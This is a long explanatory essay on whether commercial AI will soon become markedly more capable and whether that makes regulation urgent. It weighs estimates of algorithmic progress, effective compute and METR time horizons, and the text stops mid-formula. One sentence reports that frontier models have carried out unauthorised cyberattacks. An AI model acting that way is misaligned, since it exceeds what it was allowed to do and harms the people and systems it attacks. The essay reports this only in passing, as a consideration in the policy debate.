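# Will commercial AI become markedly more advanced soon, and does that make regulation more urgent?

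## What the argument says and how to state it so it can be tested

Commercial artificial intelligence (AI) means AI systems that companies sell or offer to the public, such as chatbots, coding assistants, and agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps using tools like a web browser). It excludes models that a company keeps for internal use. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build many of them.

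Governments have argued for several years over whether commercial AI needs its own laws, and much of the dispute depends on forecasts of how quickly it will advance. If AI will be far stronger in a year or two, a legislature that waits may end up writing rules for products that are already obsolete. Otherwise, early rules may burden the industry over a danger that never arrives. In a September 2026 poll, 64% of Americans said AI has been developing "too fast", the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

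### Five premises and a conclusion

People often argue that AI keeps getting better, so governments should regulate it now. Stated in full, this argument needs five premises.

1. The methods for building AI keep improving.
2. Better methods make the models that companies sell more capable.
3. The gain over the next one to two years will be marked.
4. More capable systems bring risks that present rules miss.
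5. Rules take a long time to make.

The conclusion is that governments need to regulate soon, because a rule begun after the risks are plain would take effect too late.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, states all five premises in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He expects that one or two more years on the same path would probably bring "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He says one model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed real risks to cybersecurity, and he contrasts all this with Congress, which can take several years to act. Anthropic sells these models, which is a good reason to check each premise against evidence from other sources.

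The whole argument is less likely to hold than any single premise. Suppose a reader is 80% confident in each premise, given that the ones before it hold. Their confidence in all five together is then 0.8^5, or about 33%. At 90% for each, it is 59%. Regulation could be justified even if the probability is low, because the consequences of acting and of waiting matter too. People insure their houses against fires that are far less likely than one in three. A false premise would also remove only this argument's support for regulation. Fraud by people using today's systems, for example, might justify new rules even if AI never improved again.

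The argument can fail at any step. Methods might stop improving. They might improve while companies keep the strongest models for their own use, so that customers see little of the gain. The gain might be small or confined to a few fields. Existing law might cover the new risks. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *tldr AI Regulation* (2023), recommended relying on existing laws, agencies and courts. Lawmakers also sometimes act quickly.

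Someone can accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion. An article in the National Law Review does roughly this. Its author argues that because technological progress "builds upon itself", lawmakers should show restraint, since a premature restriction would slow many dependent fields and a fixed legal definition of AI could soon be obsolete. So the argument also assumes, usually without stating it, that lawmakers already know enough to write a rule that helps. Amodei takes this objection seriously. He says that in the voluntary safety policies Anthropic wrote for itself, unimportant requirements can easily end up taking 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list.

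### The mirror argument

Opponents of regulation often follow the same steps from the opposite premise. They argue that progress is stalling, so products will change slowly and the feared risks will stay speculative. They conclude that existing law is enough and new rules would mostly add cost. An article in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, made this case in response to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of runaway AI progress. The article points out that physics, chemistry, antibiotics and railroads all reached diminishing returns. It also cites an economist's estimate that complying with existing AI regulation costs between $4 billion and $177 billion, a range wide enough to support almost any view of the burden.

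To explain the mechanism, the article quotes the economist Robin Hanson. In his model, tasks differ enormously in how much computing they need, and these amounts form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Exponential growth in computing therefore moves along the curve at a steady pace. The model is sensible, but it implies a slowdown only after the middle of the curve, because before that point each step opens up more tasks than the last. The article's case thus depends on where AI now is on the curve, for which it offers only "preliminary evidence".

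Later evidence suggests the opposite. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026. They concluded that development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, as they disclosed in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

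The mirror argument has weaknesses even if progress stalls. Products can keep improving for a while as companies spend more on computing or put existing models to better use. Existing law may already be inadequate for current systems, and the Associated Press reports that frontier models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. A slowdown would also give legislators more time, which makes regulation less urgent but not unnecessary. However, the case for relying on existing law does not depend on a slowdown, so proof that AI is speeding up would not refute it.

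### How companies make and sell a model

Knowing where in the process an improvement can enter helps us judge whether better methods reach customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of that process.

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts the weights. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, and training compute for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year.

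The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an immense body of text and code, and an algorithm adjusts its weights when it predicts badly. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet a usable assistant.

Post-training then draws out particular skills. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises bad ones. Sometimes people judge the outputs, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often do it by checking the answer or running the code. This is a large part of why AI has advanced fastest in those fields. Post-training also teaches models to reason step by step before they answer.

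Customers buy a system built around one or more models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and content filters to models such as GPT-5. Each time a customer asks something, the company runs the model, a step called inference. Giving a reasoning model more computing power during inference can improve its answers without new training.

AI products can improve in several ways, so anyone who tracks only one will misjudge progress. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scored higher on a test of PhD-level science questions. Anyone who tracked only the size of training runs would have seen a decline. Better methods made up the difference. A 2024 estimate is that they cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year.

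### Three tests of "markedly more advanced"

"Markedly" has no fixed meaning, so both sides can later claim they were right. Three measurements make the prediction testable, provided the forecaster sets the thresholds in advance. The period from late 2024 to late 2026 serves as a trial.

The most direct test is whether AI now usually completes some kind of task that it usually failed before. "Usually" can mean more than half the time, but that rate covers a group of tasks, and success may vary greatly from task to task. On software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

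AI has become markedly more advanced at clearly specified work that can be checked automatically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence ends in December 2025, lists multi-day projects among the things most experts agreed AI could not do independently. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

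The results are different for messier work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its internal agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, which is still just short of usually succeeding. AI is further behind on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though the newest models had moved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above".

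Another measure of the gain is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled people's working time, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) put GPT-4o, a widely used model of 2024, at about 6 minutes. A 40-hour week is 400 times as long. That comparison overstates the trend, because OpenAI already sold a stronger reasoning model by late 2024. A stricter baseline is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which had a time horizon of 60 minutes. From there the gain is still fortyfold. A forecast of at least a fourfold or tenfold gain would have proved correct.

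Two cautions apply to these multiples. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. AI may also handle much shorter tasks in real work than METR's tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used figures that Google and OpenAI published about tasks inside their own companies to estimate that, at an 80% success rate, AI handles tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam's figures weaken any claim that AI can do a week of anyone's job, but they do not erase the gain since 2024, because they suggest a lower level of ability, not a decline.

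The remaining test is whether an ability that AI already had becomes much cheaper. OpenAI estimated in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that the cost of a given level of intelligence had fallen about 40-fold a year. At that rate, a job that cost $100 in late 2024 would cost $2.50 a year later and about 6 cents in late 2026. The estimate comes from a company that sells AI, and it dates from November 2025, so the second year is an extrapolation. If the true rate were only tenfold a year, the job would still have dropped to $1 by late 2026. Customers may not notice the drop, because they buy more as the price falls and move on to harder work. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI agents came to $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month.

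A sceptic can accept all of this and still not be persuaded. Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who regard AI as a normal technology prefer to look at market indicators. Those indicators are a fair test of a forecast about economic effects, but they are less suited to judging risk, since a model that can break into computer systems is dangerous whether or not it sells.

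### Two common mistakes

A forecast of rapid AI progress does not by itself determine which policy to support. In a 2025 post, OpenAI predicted rapid progress and also asked for minimal new rules on almost all uses of the systems then on sale. Amodei's forecast stayed much the same for years while his advice changed. He backed transparency rules in 2025, when nobody could yet tell what form the risks would take, and called for binding rules in 2026 once he judged that the risks had arrived.

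A plan also has to account for uncertainty about when more advanced AI will arrive. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half. He rejects any plan that needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, and any plan that has no fallback if that AI arrives later.

The other mistake is to judge progress by one disappointing or impressive release, because measurements of a single model are too rough. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, though the model itself had not changed. If time horizons double every four months, two models released two months apart should differ by about 41%, which is less than that revision. A flat result or a leap between them is therefore only weak evidence of a stall or a breakthrough. Over a full year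 the same trend predicts an eightfold gain, which would be clear even with an error of that size.

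## Measure how fast the methods improve

The argument for early regulation starts from the premise that the methods for building AI keep improving. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it by the training compute it saves. Suppose one company needed 10^24 FLOP in 2023 to train a model to a certain test score, and another reached the same score a year later with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The efficiency gain for that year would be a factor of four. The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because better training data also counts towards the gain.

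A developer can take the gain as a cheaper model or spend it on a stronger one. Effective compute covers both cases. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the usual definition:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

Effective compute is how much compute the older methods would have needed to get the same result. If a company used 10^24 FLOP in both 2023 and 2024, but its methods became four times as efficient, its effective compute in 2024 would be 4 × 10^24 FLOP by 2023 standards. The figure depends heavily on which older method is used for comparison.

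The best-known measurement comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. An 8-month halving time means the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year (2^(12/8)), or 8 over two years. The confidence interval corresponds to a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year.

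In February 2026 Ho, a joint lead author of that paper, published a much higher best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% probability that the rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. His estimate includes post-training, which the 2024 paper left out. Differences in a yearly rate compound quickly. The table assumes that training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the recent rate for the largest models, or 25-fold in two years.

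| Yearly efficiency gain | Efficiency gain over two years | Growth in effective compute over two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 25× |
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 4× | 100× |
| 2.8× (halving every 8 months) | 8× | 200× |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 100× | 2,500× |
| 50× (high end of Ho's range) | 2,500× | 62,500× |

Multiplying the two growth rates assumes that a better method helps small and large training runs equally, which may well be false.

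### Two ways to estimate the gain

One approach is to find, at each date, the model that has reached a fixed score with the least training compute, and fit a line through these models on a logarithmic scale. The slope of the line is the yearly gain. This takes few assumptions, but companies rarely publish their training compute, so a line may rest on two or three models. Ho gives an example of what can go wrong. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If the training compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year, which is implausible.

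The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's pretraining loss (how badly it predicts unseen text) from its size N and the amount of training text D:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

The data determine the constants A, B, α and β. The researchers then assumed that better methods act like a bigger model and more text, so each year's improvements multiply the effective model size, N, and the effective amount of text, D, by fixed factors. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the yearly gain in compute efficiency is the product of those two factors. Such an estimate draws on hundreds of models, but its accuracy depends on the equation.

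Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide a worked case of how much can hang on one number. They combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale, and related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b rises as methods improve. The estimate of k comes from families of models that one company had trained by the same recipe at different sizes. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, and their average k was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain from better methods was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times. Using the k of the Llama 2 family (0.20) gives about 4 times a year, and using that of Llama 3.1 (0.12) gives about 20. A smaller k gives a larger gain because the less extra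 compute helps, the more of the observed improvement must have come from better methods.

Ho collected the published estimates of how fast pretraining methods improve, and with their error bars they run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Thin data and uncertain slopes explain much of this spread, but so does an assumption in his own 2024 model, which treated every laboratory as having equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill pointed out that this can make the estimate too low if the laboratories with better methods also train with more compute, because some of the benefit of their methods is attributed to compute, and too high if they train with less. Ho says the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of what he had estimated.

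The estimates also measure different things. Some cover only pretraining, while others include part of post-training, where public data on compute are scarce. Leaving out post-training can seriously understate progress, because it produced the reasoning models, whose early advantage on some science and mathematics benchmarks Ho puts at roughly a tenfold efficiency gain. Benchmark scores, by contrast, overstate real ability because companies tune their models to popular tests. Two estimates are comparable only if they cover the same period and stage of training and use the same kind of test.

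Guesses from inside the companies are not conclusive. Amodei wrote in 2025 that algorithmic progress was worth perhaps a fourfold gain each year. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that this figure involves double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips and the larger cluster runs less efficiently, so the share of its capacity in use falls from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then bring the share back to 60%, the company could call that a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who had already counted the new chips at 60% would be counting the same improvement twice. Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, offers this as a guess about what Amodei meant. The same risk arises whenever someone multiplies a company's efficiency figures by its growth in compute.

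### Some gains appear only at large scale

A tenfold gain in efficiency each year is hard to reconcile with the changes engineers have made. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a millionfold gain between them. Ho points out that the two designs do not look different enough to account for that. One possible explanation is that some improvements help more as training runs grow.

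In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this with experiments. They took a small, modern language model and swapped out one component at a time, such as the rule for adjusting the weights or the way the model records word order, then measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most swaps raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate increases multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but swapping all the components at once raised the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the published gains of separate techniques therefore overstates what they achieve together.

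The historical trend of 2.8 times a year implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. But the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, even with estimates from other papers for changes they had not tested. So they compared two designs at a range of sizes. The older one, the LSTM, reads text one piece at a time and carries a running memory forward. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and today's language models use, can relate every piece of a text directly to every earlier piece. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extrapolated the gap to 77 times at 2017 compute levels and 352 times at 2023 levels.

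They found one other change of this kind, Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the rule for splitting compute between a bigger model and more text. It made little difference to small models but gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale. All the remaining changes together gave a further 2.6-fold gain. The total gain is about 3,360-fold over 11 years, or 2.1-fold a year (the paper's first version gave 2.23). On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of it.

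The weak point is the extrapolation, which Ho calls heroic. The largest of these experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17, while the 2023 figure applies to runs of 1.3 × 10^22. When the researchers varied the measured gap between the two designs by 25% in either direction, the same two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

If they are right, a rising efficiency gain does not show that methods are improving. A company that trained a bigger Transformer every year with the same methods would see its efficiency gain over an LSTM grow by about 63% a year, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale. Its gain over an ordinary Transformer would not grow.

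Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from the first version of Gundlach's paper to estimate how much efficiency would have improved without bigger training runs. With the compute growth that took place, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, or about 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every 7 months. If every developer had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year, doubling about every 13 months. Even the lower rate overstates future progress, because almost all of that gain came from a single change, the switch to the Transformer.

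Small improvements can add up without extra scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. They have cut the time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become…*. The 82 improvements averaged about 4% each, for a 33-fold gain overall. Some of this gain comes from fitting the software to one set of chips, which can only help until the chips are running at full capacity. Byrnes notes that one 9% improvement came from just updating a software library.

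### How much of the gain is better data

Data is the other candidate for the missing factor. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares Llama 2, from 2023, with Qwen3, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. He says the two have nearly identical designs and training methods, yet Qwen3 is far stronger. He attributes almost all the difference to training data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's data contain large amounts of artificial text on mathematics, code and factual questions, aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. He adds that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-written training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, most of it apparently from AI laboratories.

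Millidge admitted that his case rested on experience and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training recipe and one public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was equivalent to a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to a 3.7-fold gain.

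Together, the better data and the better recipe gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying their separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give about 44-fold. As with Gundlach's components, separate gains shrink when developers combine them.

Tests on small models probably overstate the value of clean data. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can absorb it and still learn from it, so careful filtering may matter less at the frontier. Patel and Han also argue that the better recipes made very large training runs possible, a benefit their experiment could not capture. Without those improvements, big runs tend to break down or run out of memory. Most of the text collections they tested are selections from the same web archive, and filtering a fixed archive can improve the data only so far. Further gains from data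 then depend largely on whether AI-written text can extend the supply, which they did not test.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that data contributed at most about a threefold improvement. This conflicts less than it seems to with Patel and Han's result. Gundlach's team measured pretraining loss, which is always relative to a particular set of text and so is poorly suited to comparing datasets. Patel and Han measured answers to questions, which well-chosen text improves directly.

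A simpler way to check the split is to look at one old model. GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has since matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests with a model that cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could explain a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, tuning to the hardware 2.5 and better data 8, which multiply to 600. The split is guesswork, but it shows how what looks like one trend in cost can have four causes, only some of which will continue.

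Ho thinks data and scale both matter but neither fully explains the fast estimates. Some studies left out models trained on artificial text and still found very rapid gains.

### Progress at the frontier and catching up

"Algorithmic progress" can mean either the gains that better methods bring to the best available model or the speed at which cheaper models catch up with what the best model could do a year or two ago. Catching up is usually faster because someone has already shown that the result is possible and developers can copy earlier work.

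Developers copy models mainly through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT model for about 3% of the training compute. Researchers normally count only the small model's compute, so distillation looks like a huge efficiency gain. But it cannot produce a model beyond the frontier unless someone first trains the larger model.

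Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured both kinds of progress in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to relate each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. Ten times more compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. They then expressed the advantage of later models as an equivalent increase in compute. Between the earliest and latest periods, methods that spread across the whole field had the same effect as 7.5 times more compute. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the equivalent increase was roughly 3.5 times a year, close to the 2024 estimate.

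Over the same period, the training compute of the best-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. The 5,000-fold figure may be too high, because they started from Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. At fivefold growth a year, compute would have risen only about 14-fold in those 20 months. If 14-fold is closer to the truth, scale accounts for a little over half of the growth in effective compute, in logarithmic terms, and shared methods account for the rest.

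Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. The compute needed to reach a modest fixed score (15% after a correction for guessing) fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Microsoft's models were about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers. This fits the data explanation, because Microsoft is known for its small Phi models, which learned largely from artificial text. But a model can also score higher on a test because its training text resembles the test.

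The highest estimate of catch-up speed comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Scher set a series of score levels on an index of ten benchmarks and tracked which models from 2023 to 2025 reached each level with the least training compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year for the median level, and by a factor of about 60 in an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most. He forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

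The estimates vary greatly between score levels, from a yearly gain of about 30,000 times at a score of 45 to 2.1 times at 50. In the comments on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, the full version of Scher's post, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that such erratic results show the method is unreliable. He suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 but the weighted average fell from about 60 to 44, and Shah withdrew that part of his criticism. He still thought the figures were too high, because later models are more likely to have trained for the tests and reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use. Yet he forecast a fall of about 13 times for the next year, which Scher also found quite likely. The median of 16 is therefore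 a more defensible summary than the weighted average of 60.

With fast catch-up, many more developers can soon build what only the richest could build before, and a legal threshold based on training compute becomes outdated sooner. Fast catch-up does not imply that next year's best model will be 16 times better by any measure.

### What it takes to invent a better method

Whether methods will keep improving also depends on how much compute it takes to invent them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two strong models whose developers published unusually full accounts of their training. He estimated how much compute the researchers had used for each innovation, based on its original paper.

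A quarter of the innovations needed almost no compute to develop, because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics and can be tested in a short run. For the others, the compute used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more money. The amounts of compute were still often small. For example, the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Barnett calculates that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if each team had been limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

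Published papers leave out failed experiments and most of the later tests of whether an idea works in a large model, so the research took more compute than they report. The catalogue also misses whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably learn to use it more sparingly.

Barnett's result is compatible with Gundlach's. The Transformer took little compute to invent, but most of its advantage came later, as other developers trained far larger models with it. An idea that helps only in very large models will look unremarkable in a small test, so a team without much compute may drop it. Limits on compute might therefore slow progress considerably while doing little to stop people from having ideas.

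### Whether better methods are enough on their own

The evidence strongly supports the premise that methods keep improving. Even Patel and Han's low figure, which comes from small models and public recipes, is a 57% improvement a year. It is much harder to defend the stronger claim that better algorithms alone will make AI steadily more capable.

The *Rosetta Stone* paper by Ho, Denain and colleagues contains the most direct estimate. On their scale, frontier models gained 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They calculated that with no growth in training compute, better methods would still have added about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the total. That estimate ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, or from under a fifth of the total to nine-tenths, depending on which family of Llama models they used for the slope. The calculation also assumes that gains do not depend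 on scale. If they do, better methods alone could deliver a smaller share.

The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year, and Forethought's figure for improvement in methods is 3.3 times a year. Together, these imply that effective compute grows roughly 13.5 times a year. If companies stopped enlarging their training runs, that growth would drop to about 3.3 times a year, provided that gains from methods don't depend on scale. If they do, methods would also improve more slowly, and growth would drop to about 1.9 times a year or less.

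Progress has not been steady either. The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling were rare jumps. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer, improvements to the core learning method since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. The move to reasoning models in 2024 was another jump, and it came in post-training, which most of the estimates barely cover.

The source of progress can shift, as it has at OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The blogger Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. The loss then fell steeply in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly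 to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation of the research. He does not separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs, but a METR employee whom Zvi quotes thinks efficiency was a very large component.

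## Read the capability trends and project them forward

Effective compute measures the inputs to a model. To forecast what companies will sell, we also need a measure of model performance, with enough readings over enough years to show a trend. Forecasters in late 2026 mostly rely on METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's capabilities index and pretraining loss. These measures use very different units, so it helps to know how each one works before projecting its trend.

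### How METR measures a time horizon

For years researchers tracked AI with one benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) at a time. Models soon got nearly every question right, so the scores no longer separated strong models from stronger ones. Someone then wrote a harder benchmark, but nobody could compare its scores with the old ones. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, on the blog Second Thoughts, explains that METR avoided this problem by placing all tasks on a common scale, the time a skilled person needs to do them.

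METR's original 2025 study combined three sets of tasks. One consists of 66 single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, contains research problems that most human experts can make progress on given a full eight hours. METR timed skilled people on the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then gave the same tasks to AI models and automatically checked whether each attempt worked.

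Models fail more often as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds on 88% of 15-minute tasks, 73% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 27% of 16-hour tasks, its time horizon is four hours. Its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less, so the choice of success rate changes the horizon about sevenfold. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of four hours at the stricter 80% rate in early 2026.

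A model's time horizon describes the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take human programmers. People often mistake it for the time the model can work without supervision. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a co-author of the METR study, opens with the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which METR gave a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model itself may finish tasks of that length much sooner.

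METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR had acknowledged. A computer must be able to score every task, and the model never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. It seldom has to economise on a limited resource, and its mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Witkin adds that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers.

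This objection affects the level of the time horizon more than its growth. Naam reports an estimate that an expert in a particular field may work up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. If experts were ten times as fast on every task, every model's horizon would be ten times too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error changed with the length of the task. This is possible, because someone who knows a codebase well may save a larger share of the time on a week's work than on a five-minute fix.

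Automatic scoring can also pass work that people would reject. According to METR's *Notes*, a running list of its shorter research, project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. The horizon would be shorter if it counted only work a colleague would accept.

### Time horizons in 2026

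These figures come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last column is calculated from the rows on either side of each gap.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

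The figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and failed too few for METR to tell where its limit lay. David Rein of METR warned: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR had already enlarged the set in January from 170 tasks to 228, including an increase from 14 to 31 in tasks that take eight hours or more. But 31 long tasks are few when the best models can do many of them.

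Saturation also makes the results depend more on the analyst's choices. METR (2026) found that correcting a single modelling mistake cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less, which made the recent trend less steep.

Saturation hides progress on an ordinary benchmark because no model can score above 100%. On METR's chart it can also exaggerate progress, because there is no clear upper limit on the estimate for a model that rarely fails. In both cases, the newest and highest point is less reliable than the earlier ones.

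The best available figure for late 2026 is the one already given for GPT-6 Astra, about a 40-hour working week. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reached a similar figure of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models by converting scores on a capability index into task lengths. His estimate therefore also depends on how good that index is.

### What a point on the Epoch index means

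The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) pools many benchmarks into one score, so that no single test decides the result. The statistics come from the theory of exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the method for a mathematics index that it designed to be comparable with the ECI. The chance that model i answers question j correctly is

P = σ(a_j × (θ_i − b_j))

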